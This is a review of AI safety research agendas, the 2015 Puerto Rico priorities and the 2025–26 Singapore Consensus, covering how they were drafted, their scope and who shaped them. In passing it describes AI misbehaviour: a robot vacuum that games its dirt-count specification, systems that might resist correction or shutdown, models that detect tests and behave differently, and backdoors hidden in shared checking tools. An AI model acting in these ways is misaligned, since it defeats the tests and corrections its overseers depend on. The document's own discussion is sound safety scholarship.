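# Research agendas from AI safety conferences: the 2015 research priorities and the Singapore Consensus

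## The two meetings and the documents they produced

AI safety research looks for ways to make AI systems trustworthy, a different aim from making them more powerful. Individual researchers, companies and funders mostly decide for themselves what to study, but twice in a decade a large group of experts met and tried to agree on what the whole field should work on. The first group met in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) published the resulting list of problems, the 2015 priorities, as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The second group met in Singapore in April 2025, and Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) published the result as the *Singapore Consensus*. A further meeting in May 2026 led to a revision, the 2026 edition.

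More than ten years after the Puerto Rico meeting, three questions are worth asking: how the drafters chose their problems and which disciplines had a say, what became of each family of problems between 2015 and 2026, and whether money and research went to the problems the agendas prioritized. The last question is the hardest because answering it requires showing that research happened because of an agenda, not merely after it.

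### What a convened agenda is

A convened agenda is a list of research problems that an expert meeting produces and its participants support. That support is limited. In 2015, people signed a letter of a few paragraphs, with the longer list of problems attached as examples. In Singapore, the contributors took part as individuals, so an OpenAI researcher's name on the list of contributors doesn't commit OpenAI to anything.

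A single institute can write a bolder agenda than a conference can, because nobody outside the institute has to accept its premise. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, wrote a technical agenda on aligning a superintelligence with human interests, which Russell and colleagues cite. People who convene a hundred experts can't start from a premise that half of them reject, so they tend to list more problems and commit to fewer theories. They can also draw on the work of single organisations, as Song and colleagues did with frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others.

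A literature review, by contrast, sets out what researchers already know. The nearest example is the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), to which 96 experts contributed. It summarises the evidence on what AI can do and what risks it poses, and recommends no specific policies. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), also summarises the evidence and identifies gaps in it. An agenda selects which of such gaps to work on. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe their 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus as an "agenda-focused complement" to that review. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio chairs the review and also helped to plan both Singapore documents.

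Statements of principles, such as the AI Principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, name qualities that AI systems ought to have, like transparency, robustness and accountability, but leave open how an engineer would achieve them. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, written by officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), argues that the Singapore Consensus gives those values "operational clarity". IMDA staff helped to coordinate the writing of the Consensus, so they are not neutral judges of it, but the distinction between principles and a research agenda is sound. Where a principle says that systems should be robust, an agenda lists the problems that engineers must still solve to make them so.

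### The forerunner: the AAAI panel of 2008–09

Russell and colleagues call their paper a continuation of earlier efforts and name one, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's scientific society. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft commissioned the panel while president of the association and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the two chairs. After months of email and telephone calls, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. The parallel was deliberate, but Horvitz and Selman (2009) explained in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the biologists had faced an urgent problem and a moratorium on experiments, whereas many AI researchers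 found progress in their own field disappointingly slow.

The panel worked in three subgroups. The first examined long-term fears, including the "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. Its members doubted that this would happen or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale, and they suggested telling the public so. They still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. The second studied nearer-term problems: privacy, passing control smoothly between machines and people, and the chance that criminals or hostile governments would build malware that learns. The third dealt with law and ethics, such as who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake.

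Most of these subjects came up again in 2015. In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the Puerto Rico meeting, Selman recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency, and reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the long-running Stanford project of that name back to the same panel.

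### Puerto Rico, January 2015

Selman attributed the change mainly to machines starting to see and hear. For fifty years, researchers had built planning and reasoning methods that assumed perception would come from elsewhere. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, was now providing it. Its core ideas dated from the 1980s but had lacked the necessary computing power and data. Russell and colleagues list the successes of the day as speech recognition, image classification, autonomous vehicles, machine translation, legged locomotion and question answering, each handled by a separate system. Machines still lacked common sense. Selman gave the example of a sentence about a large ball that crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". It was an open question whether a machine could tell if "it" referred to the ball or the table.

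The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation founded in 2014, ran the meeting in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Galef's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) describes it as the institute's first conference. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the programme and other details. The eleven-person scientific organising committee included Horvitz, Selman, Russell, Tegmark and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. Money and organisational support came from Jaan Tallinn (a founder of Skype), the institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The group photograph shows just under 80 people. The organisers excluded the press and promised that nobody's remarks would circulate without permission. The four themes were AI and the economy, how and when human-level AI might arrive, the intelligence explosion, and law and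 ethics.

An open letter followed within days. On 11 January, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatures from AI scientists and safety researchers. The total later passed 8,000 and has since reached 11,251, according to the letter's own page, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, three of the best-known researchers in deep learning, as well as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The letter recommends research to ensure that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and adds that there are concrete directions to pursue now. Much of that is hard to object to, so the signatures are good evidence that the subject had become respectable but weak evidence that the signatories agreed on any particular problem in the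 attached list.

That list is *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, a paper by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. Dewey (2015) posted a version dated 23 January, and *AI Magazine* printed the finished ten-page article in December. The same issue reprinted the open letter as a *Letter to the Editor* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015). Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, Dewey was a research fellow at Oxford, and Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute.

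The paper has a short-term section and a long-term section. The short-term section starts with economic questions about which jobs machines will take and when, which markets AI might disrupt, what policies would reduce the harm, and whether measures like GDP would still be informative. It then covers law and ethics, including autonomous weapons, privacy, liability for self-driving cars, and the ethical duties of machines and their builders. It ends with computer science, under the headings of verification, validity, security, and control.

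The long-term half covers, under the same four headings, what would change if AI came to surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues argue that a non-negligible probability of this is enough to justify a modest investment, much as a small chance of fire justifies insuring a house, but they don't claim that it will happen. Under the control heading, for example, they ask how to build a corrigible system, meaning one that does not resist being corrected, repurposed or shut down.

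### The basic terms

The paper uses a household example, taken from Russell's textbook, that illustrates all the main terms. In it, an engineer instructs a robot vacuum cleaner to pick up as much dirt as possible. That instruction is the specification, a precise statement of how the system should behave.

Verification means showing that the system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?"). In its strict form, it is a mathematical proof that the behaviour satisfies the requirements ψ whenever the surroundings satisfy some assumptions φ. Here φ might include "the floor has no stairs" and ψ is the rule about dirt. Even if the engineer proves this, the robot can still fail its owner in two ways. If φ is false because the house has stairs, the robot can fall down them. ψ can also be wrong. If the robot can empty its own bin, it can pick up the most dirt by repeatedly emptying the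 bin onto the carpet and cleaning it up, which meets the specification perfectly but never leaves the floor clean.

Validation is meant to catch that second mistake. It means showing that the specification is what people need ("did I build the right system?"). The better requirement is about how clean the floor is. Russell and colleagues point out that no proof can show that a specification is desirable, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

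Control means monitoring the robot while it is running and intervening when it misbehaves, as when the owner notices the heap on the carpet and presses the off switch. An evaluation tests what a system can do or tends to do, to judge its risk. Most buyers would want one done before they bring the robot home.

The two documents use these words differently. The Singapore Consensus uses "validation" for what the 2015 priorities call "validity", and uses "validity" for how well a test measures what it claims to measure. Verification meant proving formal properties in 2015, but the Singapore Consensus also accepts "qualitative or quantitative justifications", so a good enough argument from test results could count. The 2015 definition of control requires meaningful *human* control, while the Singapore definition mentions only monitoring and intervention, both of which a machine could do.

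### Singapore, April 2025

By 2025 a single system could do most of the tasks that had needed separate systems in 2015, and many others. The Singapore Consensus is mainly about general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do, or be adapted to do, a wide range of tasks. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the leading example. Many of these models also handled images, sound and video. Developers were putting much of their effort into agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, for instance by operating a computer. Hundreds of millions of people were already using general-purpose AI, so the experts in Singapore could study the kind of system they were worried about, which those in Puerto Rico had largely had to imagine.

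The Singapore government hosted the meeting on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) announced the document on 8 May. Davies (2025) reported in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* that the timing had political significance, because the United States and Britain had refused in February to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Tegmark told Davies that the Paris summit had wrongly suggested that people disagree about AI safety, and that the Singapore meeting had shown otherwise. This is a little generous, since scientists can agree on what to study far more easily than governments can agree on what to do. Even so, the range of contributors is striking, with people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and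 xAI alongside people from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the government safety institutes of Britain, Japan and Korea.

Some of the people involved in 2015 were involved again in Singapore. Russell and Tegmark sat on the eight-person planning committee, as did Bengio, who had signed the 2015 letter. Jacob Steinhardt, who had gone to Puerto Rico as a doctoral student, was one of the contributors.

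Song and colleagues arrange the research in layers, so that each layer can catch what the one before it missed. The layers are:

- risk assessment, which covers evaluations, forecasts of AI's effects on society, and ways for outsiders to test a system securely;
- development, which runs from specification and validation through design to verification;
- control, which covers monitoring and intervention, both for single systems and for the wider "ecosystem" of AI in use.

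The Singapore Consensus covers only technical research, not research on AI policy. Unlike the 2015 priorities, it describes areas of mutual interest, where competing companies or countries benefit from sharing safety research. Its model is aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but still exchange safety information.

### The 2026 edition

The hosts had called the Singapore Consensus a living document, and they revised it after a year. The second meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, again with more than 100 participants, this time from 13 countries. (IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* gives the start date as 17 May.) On the opening day, Teo (2026) asked researchers for systems that are easier to test and monitor (*Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). The new edition came out in July.

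Bengio and colleagues report that AI-enabled cyberattacks and sexual imagery had risen steeply in the interim, and that models could detect when they were being tested and behave differently as a result. They estimate that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. They conclude that preventing harm is not enough, so they give societal resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from AI misuse and failures, its own section. The year before, it had been a short subsection under control.

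They also add a companion report on agents, organised around ten principles. "Least privilege", for example, means an agent should have no more access than its task requires, and "interruptibility" means people can stop it. The report is closer to a guide to good practice than to a research agenda, and was written because companies were already putting agents to work. Another addition sorts the research priorities by policy area, from cyber misuse to child safety, although policy research itself remains out of scope.

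The tables of contents compare as follows.

| Subject | 2015 priorities | Singapore Consensus (2025) | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic effects | A short-term part of their own | Under risk assessment | Under risk assessment |
| Law, ethics and policy | A short-term part of their own | Policy research excluded | Policy research excluded |
| Specification and validation | "Validity", short and long term | Under development | Under development |
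| Verification | Short and long term | Under development | Under development |
| Security | Short and long term | Mainly under development | Mainly under development |
| Control | Short and long term | A main area | A main area |
| Risk assessment | No heading | A main area | A main area |
| Societal resilience | No heading | Under control | A main area |
| Risk management for agents | No heading | No heading | Companion report |

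The table does not show how much the systems being studied had changed. Self-driving cars appear throughout the short-term half of the 2015 priorities, in the passages on liability, ethics, verification and control. Bengio and colleagues mention them once when setting out their scope, as an example of what the 2026 edition does not cover.

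## How the drafters chose and limited the problems

Nobody published minutes of either drafting process, but most of the steps can be reconstructed from the Puerto Rico programme, the acknowledgements in the 2015 paper and the Singapore drafters' account of their method. The Puerto Rico list seems to have come from discussion at the conference. In Singapore, a committee wrote a draft and the participants then commented on it.

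### Puerto Rico: from four themes to a list of examples

The Future of Life Institute says the goal of the January 2015 meeting was to identify promising research directions. The first morning had one review talk on each of the four themes: Ryan Calo on law, Erik Brynjolfsson on economics, Richard Sutton on how and when people might build human-level AI, and Stuart Russell on the long-term future. Each theme then had a three-hour session, typically with a few 20-minute talks and a panel. Two afternoons also included time for breakout groups on the beach, which had 15 minutes to report back.

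Several topics from the sessions reappear in the paper. Economics and law became the first two parts of its short-term half. The "containment problem" came up in the session on the intelligence explosion, and Russell and colleagues went on to propose research on "containers" for AI systems that might behave badly. The programme and the paper even share a joke that car makers who halve the number of road deaths will get thousands of lawsuits and no thank-you notes. (The programme puts annual American road deaths at 32,000 and the paper at roughly 40,000.) The programme had no session on verification, validity or security, so those headings presumably came from the drafters or from the breakout groups, whose discussions stayed private.

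In the acknowledgements, Russell and colleagues credit two of the local organisers, János Kramár and Richard Mallah, with "major input" into the first version, and thank 18 people by name, along with "many others", for feedback. Sixteen of the 18 are in the group photograph. Several had written on subjects in the list, and the paper cites their work: Calo's proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission, Michael Osborne's study of which jobs machines could take over, and Heather Roff's papers on autonomous weapons. Asking specialists is a sensible way to get the details right, but it made the contents depend partly on who had been invited. The version dated 23 January came only 18 days after the meeting ended, which left little time for a systematic search of the literature.

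Russell and colleagues describe the problems in their 2015 research priorities as examples and warn twice that the list is not exhaustive. They give no criterion for including one problem and leaving out another, and readers can't tell whether they considered and rejected any others.

### The insurance argument

Russell and colleagues do argue for including one whole class of problems, the long-term ones. They compare working on these problems to buying home insurance. The argument requires only a non-negligible chance that AI will come to surpass people at most cognitive tasks, and they write that few experts would say with great confidence that the chance is negligible.

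"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" gives two famous examples to show why confident dismissals deserve suspicion. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1956 Britain's Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge".

The argument suited a mixed group because the drafters didn't have to settle when human-level AI would arrive. Someone who expected it within 20 years could accept the argument, and so could someone who put the chance of it arriving this century at 5%.

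The argument is less convincing as logic. Two anecdotes show that eminent people are sometimes wrong to call something impossible, but not how often. The insurance analogy is a bigger problem, because insurance pays a sum fixed by contract after a fire, while safety research provides no compensation after a disaster. The research is more like rewiring a house, which is worth the money only if the electrician can find the faulty wires.

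The chance of a fire is therefore only one of the things the owner needs to know. Let *p* be the probability that such AI arrives, *h* the probability that it then causes a disaster if nobody does the research, *r* the fraction of that risk which the research removes, and *L* the size of the loss. Judged by expected losses alone, research that costs *C* is worth doing when

*p* × *h* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

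The insurance passage is only about *p*. Suppose that *p* and *h* are both 10% and that the loss would be $1 trillion. The expected loss is then $10 billion, and a $10 million research programme pays for itself if it removes a thousandth of the risk. That is a small reduction, so the conclusion can hold even if the analogy is poor.

The argument fails if *r* is practically zero, and in 2015 a sceptic could reasonably have thought it was. Nobody knew how the dangerous systems would work, so it might have been better to save the money until somebody did. Russell and colleagues partly answer this objection elsewhere in the paper. They describe work on corrigible systems as "tractable and useful", and much of the verification research they propose would also help with ordinary software.

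Even if the argument succeeds, it justifies a budget but doesn't show how to divide it. Because *p* is the same for every long-term problem on the list, the argument equally supports research on shutting systems down and research on the foundations of decision theory. To choose between them, a funder would need an estimate of *r* for each.

### Singapore: from existing frameworks to a consultation draft

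Song and colleagues started mainly from the *International AI Safety Report*. They also name 13 other frameworks they drew on, from AI companies, Britain's AI safety institute, the American standards agency NIST and groups of academics. The eight-person planning committee turned this material into a consultation draft. All eight members gave a university or an academic research institute as their affiliation, so people from companies and governments contributed mainly at the next stage, when the committee sent the draft to every participant. The draft then went through several rounds of revision, based on written comments and discussion in person. The meeting lasted one day and the finished document came out 12 days later, so the committee had probably settled the structure before the meeting.

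Because the drafters started from 14 documents, they were less likely to miss a well-known problem than a neglected one, which would have had to come from a participant's comment.

For the 2026 edition, the drafters revised the existing text and kept the rounds of feedback. All eight committee members stayed and six more joined, giving industry and the host government seats on the committee. The new members included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, and Wan Sie Lee of Singapore's IMDA.

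The drafters also changed how they chose problems, highlighting research that events since the previous meeting had made more urgent. For example, after models became much better at hacking, the drafters called for harder tests of that ability. For the companion report on agents, they asked leading developers how they were already managing the risks.

### What the scope rules left out

Besides keeping to technical research and concentrating on general-purpose AI, the Singapore drafters aimed to set down points of broad consensus.

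Limiting the Singapore Consensus to technical research excluded most of the legal and ethical questions in the 2015 priorities, though Song and colleagues write that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety. Some of the resulting boundaries are odd, such as including forecasts of AI's effects on jobs as risk assessment but excluding the question of what a government should do for people who lose their jobs.

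The focus on general-purpose AI leaves out self-driving cars and other narrow systems, even though a flaw in the software of a million cars could kill a lot of people.

"Broad consensus" is the hardest of the three to define. Song and colleagues mention no vote or threshold, whereas the organisers of the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles kept only those that at least 90% of attendees supported. Song and colleagues also say they tried to include the topics researchers suggested. The document has no budget, so adding a topic takes no money from the others. A researcher who thinks interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) is overrated has little reason to object to a paragraph about it. The consensus therefore probably means that few people objected to including a topic, which is much weaker than agreeing that it should be funded before the others.

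### Research that rivals can share

The Singapore drafters label some of the problems as areas of mutual interest, but they didn't use the label to decide which problems to include. Their examples are certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. They take the idea from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Bengio and several other contributors to the Singapore Consensus are among that paper's 22 authors.

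Bucknall and colleagues begin with cases in which enemies cooperated. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both sides wanted to avoid an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

The paper then considers the risks of rivals such as the United States and China working together on AI safety. The work could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, or expose other secrets, such as weak points in a country's power grid. It could also let a rival do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The paper rates four kinds of research against these risks.

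| Area of research | More capable AI everywhere | Help for the rival | Exposure of secrets | Chance to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

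Protocols are agreed procedures, such as rules for reporting AI incidents. They do well because the parties mostly write down what they all already know. The remaining worry is that countries sometimes push for international standards that favour their own companies.

Verification has a wider meaning here than in the two agendas. It covers any way of checking a claim about an AI system or the resources behind it, such as how much computing power a country used to train a model. The parties can agree in advance on which facts to check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let others fly over and photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A rival might still build a backdoor into a jointly developed checking tool and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

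Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A shared computing cluster that can run safety experiments can also train a dangerous model.

A subtler problem with evaluations is that finding the worst a model can do requires techniques that bring out its best performance, and those techniques can be valuable in themselves. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some of their systems. Testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon also requires knowledge that governments keep secret.

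Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation, though they don't advise against the other two. The Singapore Consensus cites them in support of sharing risk evaluations, which doesn't fit well with that conclusion. The word "certain" in the Singapore text may account for the difference, since rivals can safely share some evaluations, such as a test for biased or false answers. But the tests that matter most for catastrophic risk are the hardest to share.

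The ratings are the authors' own judgements, and they cover the dangers of cooperation but not its benefits. They also leave out much of the Singapore agenda, such as how to train a model to behave well. In the 2026 edition, the drafters redefined an area of mutual interest as research on which developers can collaborate with little downside. This definition is closer to what Bucknall and colleagues assessed, but it drops the stronger claim that sharing is in a developer's own interest.

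### Does an unranked list set priorities?

Both groups called their problems "priorities", but neither ranked them. The lists set priorities only in the sense that they include some topics and leave out others. A government that had never funded AI safety research could learn from either document what such research consists of, but a foundation with $10 million to spend couldn't learn which of the dozens of worthwhile topics to fund first.

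Health researchers have worked on this difficulty for decades. According to *Ethics and health research priority setting* (Millum, Sandman and Pinxten, 2024), anyone who sets research priorities has to decide how to find candidate problems, what criteria to rank them by, and who takes part in what role. The Puerto Rico and Singapore drafters decided how to find the problems and who would take part in what role, but they didn't choose criteria for ranking the problems.

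One of the most widely used methods for setting health research priorities is CHNRI, named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative. Rudan (2025) describes how it works in *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*. The organisers first fix the context, such as the country, the population and how soon they want results. They then ask dozens of experts for research ideas and merge the duplicates, which typically leaves 100 to 200. The experts answer a few yes-or-no questions about each idea, leaving blanks where they don't know enough. The standard questions are whether researchers could answer the research question, whether the answer would lead to an effective treatment, whether people could afford and deliver that treatment, whether it could prevent much disease, and whether it would make health fairer. An idea's score on each question is the percentage of experts who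 said yes, and its overall score is the average. Funders or members of the public can give some questions more weight.

To see how this would work for AI, suppose that 50 experts judge two problems on three criteria. Problem A is to prove that an AI system will never take a forbidden action. Problem B is to build a better test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks.

| Criterion | Problem A: yes answers | Problem B: yes answers |
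|---|---|---|
| Researchers could solve it within five years | 15 of 50 (30%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| A solution would prevent serious harm | 45 of 50 (90%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Developers would use it | 30 of 50 (60%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Plain average | 60% | 73% |
| Average with harm counted three times | 72% | 64% |

Problem B has the higher plain average. If a funder counts preventing harm twice, the two problems tie, and if the funder counts it three times, Problem A scores higher. The scores don't settle which problem should come first, but they show that the disagreement is about how much weight to give preventing harm. An unranked list would include both problems without showing this.

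The James Lind Alliance, which brings together patients, carers and clinicians in Britain and elsewhere, works differently. As Millum and colleagues describe it, the organisers collect questions from these groups and from existing reviews, and remove any that research has already answered. That usually leaves 60 to 70. A survey cuts the list to between 20 and 30, and a workshop of 12 to 30 people agrees on a top ten. The alliance excludes the drug industry and researchers who aren't also clinicians, patients or carers, and a similar rule in Singapore would have excluded most of the participants.

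Formal methods are not standard even in health. Millum and colleagues cite a review of 2,145 research priorities that programmes at the World Health Organization's headquarters set between 2002 and 2017. Only about one in eight came from CHNRI or the two other formal methods that the reviewers counted. Most programmes consulted experts, often alongside a literature review, much as the Singapore drafters did.

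A high ranking also doesn't guarantee funding. In 2009, the World Health Organization showed funders the 50 top-scoring ideas from five CHNRI exercises on child deaths and asked them to divide an imaginary $100 between the ideas. Rudan, who designed the method and coordinated the meeting, reports that the funders' views often differed from those of the researchers. The methods also get little scrutiny. Jongsma, van Seventer and colleagues interviewed 30 people involved in a project to set research priorities for childhood arthritis, partly because most publications discuss the resulting list and not how people arrived at it (*Recommendations from a James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership*, 2020).

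### A survey that ranked AI safety problems

In May 2025, the month the Singapore Consensus came out, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a ranking of AI safety research areas. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Expert Survey* that no existing overview of the field, including the Singapore Consensus, ranks research directions. They divided technical safety research into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew about. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

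The respondents rated each area from 1 to 5 on two statements. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings, for a maximum score of 25. They dropped 29 areas with too few ratings, leaving 76.

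| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting what models will be able to do as they grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 to 4 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
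| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 44 | Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |
| 54 | Formal verification | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 11 |
| 75 | Hidden biases of training algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 | 3 |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

Practical testing and monitoring ranked highest, and the theory of deep learning ranked last. Formal verification's rank is striking because verification was the first computer science heading in the 2015 priorities. Two other subjects from the long-term half of that paper, decision theory and reasoning by agents that are part of their own environment, ranked 53rd and 59th.

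This is weak evidence that the 2015 drafters chose badly. The survey asked what $10 million could achieve in two years, which puts slow, fundamental work at a disadvantage, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Controlling access to models got one of the highest scores for importance but fell to 44th because respondents doubted that $10 million would be enough.

The rankings are also uncertain because few people rated each area. If one of the four people who rated the top area's tractability had scored it a point lower, the area would have dropped to third. Rudan reports that CHNRI rankings become stable with 45 to 55 scorers, and no area in this survey had more than 16. Respondents rated the fields they worked in, so a high score may partly reflect their enthusiasm for their own field. All the areas under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy dropped out for lack of ratings, not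 because they scored low. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as directional.

The drafters of the two agendas could fairly reply that they were not trying to rank the problems. Russell and colleagues offered only examples, to show that there was useful work to begin on. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, written by Singapore officials, describes the Consensus as "not merely a list of ideas" but a shared roadmap that will change with the technology. A single ranking might not suit everyone, since no single body funds AI safety research and the best project for a university may be a poor one for a company. The Singapore layers are also supposed to back each other up, so putting all the money into the highest-ranked one could be a mistake. A ranking would date quickly too. O'Brien and colleagues note that new problems had appeared since their survey closed, as models arrived that reason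 at length before they answer. People might also have been less willing to put their names to a document that ranked their own field last.

These are good reasons not to publish a single ranking, but they don't explain why the drafters published no scores at all. More than 100 experts attended the Singapore meeting, about twice as many as Rudan says a stable ranking needs. The organisers could have asked them to rate every topic for importance and tractability, then published the two averages separately. The 2026 edition does list the research that experts consider most urgent in each policy area, but its account of the process mentions no vote or scoring.

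## Which disciplines shaped each agenda

Neither group of drafters scored its problems against criteria, so the contents of both lists depended heavily on who took part and what they had read. Four kinds of record help to show which disciplines influenced the lists. Lists of organisers show who chose the themes and the guests. The programme shows whom the participants heard before the drafters wrote the list. Acknowledgements and contributor lists show who could comment, but not whether a comment changed anything. The works cited show which literatures the drafters used, although people also cite works they didn't rely on.

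### Puerto Rico: who spoke and who commented

The table covers the scientific organisers and speakers the Future of Life Institute names for the 2015 meeting, and the people Russell and colleagues thank by name for feedback. Each person appears under the field of their post or main publications. Founders of AI companies count as AI researchers, and founders of other companies as "other".

| Field | Organisers | Speakers | Named commenters |
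|---|---|---|---|
| AI and computer science | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| Economics and business | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Law | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Philosophy and ethics | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Physics | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 17 | 18 |

AI researchers organised the meeting but gave fewer than half of the talks. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT spoke on economics, and Ryan Calo and David Vladeck on law. The third group of speakers was the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom; Heather Roff, who writes on the ethics of war; and Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who studies moral judgement. Most of the commenters, however, were AI researchers. A few of the classifications are debatable. For example, Michael Osborne spoke about jobs but is counted as an AI researcher because he works on machine learning.

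Russell and colleagues numbered their 85 references in the order in which they first cite them, so it is easy to see how many each part of the paper uses. The next table sets these numbers beside the speakers, including the four who gave the opening review talks. (One more reference is in the introduction.)

| Conference theme | Speakers | Matching part of the paper | Works first cited there |
|---|---|---|---|
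| Economics | Brynjolfsson, McAfee, Manyika, Osborne | Economic impact | 12 |
| Law and ethics | Calo, Greene, Roff, Vladeck | Law and ethics | 13 |
| Human-level AI: how and when | Sutton, Hassabis, George, Mitchell | Opening of the long-term half | 2 |
| The long-term future and the intelligence explosion | Russell, Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn, Musk | Rest of the long-term half | 33 |
| No session | None | Short-term computer science | 24 |

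The guests from economics and law had the clearest influence. They wrote or co-wrote 10 of the 25 works first cited in the parts on those subjects, which is good evidence that they shaped those parts. It also means that the paper's account of both subjects came largely from the few specialists on the programme.

The session on how and when people might build human-level AI contributed almost nothing to the 2015 research priorities. The corresponding section cites only two references, the sources for its quotations from Rutherford and Woolley.

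Eight of the 33 works cited in the long-term half have Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein or Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, a small institute, among their authors. MIRI published most of these eight itself as technical reports. They are the source of several of the paper's more unusual topics, such as how a system should reason about a world that contains it.

Physicists contributed more as organisers than as a source of ideas. Tegmark co-wrote the paper, and his fellow physicist Anthony Aguirre helped organise the meeting and commented on the draft. But only two references are recognisably about physics. One is Tegmark's paper on "friendly" AI as a challenge for physics, cited for a question about how a machine's concepts would carry over to radically new situations.

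### Singapore: companies, governments and non-profits

Six of the eight people on the 2025 planning committee were computer scientists. The others were Tegmark and Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University. *The Singapore Consensus* also lists 106 individual contributors, but gives their employers and not their fields, so they can only be counted by employer. The nearest 2015 equivalent to this list is the 29 people whom the Puerto Rico programme names as speakers or panellists.

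The count uses the first employer listed. Public research institutes, such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences, count as universities. The Frontier Model Forum counts as a company because AI companies founded it, and the OECD and the EU's AI Office count as governments.

| Employer | Puerto Rico programme, 2015 | Singapore contributors, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 19 (66%) | 39 (37%) |
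| Companies | 9 (31%) | 20 (19%) |
| Non-profit organisations | 1 (3%) | 26 (25%) |
| Governments | 0 | 21 (20%) |
| Total | 29 | 106 |

The number of company staff rose from nine in 2015 to 20 in 2025, but their share fell. The kind of company changed more. The nine in 2015 included a McKinsey consultant, Google's chief lawyer and Elon Musk. In 2025, 11 of the 20 worked for six large developers of general-purpose AI, namely Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

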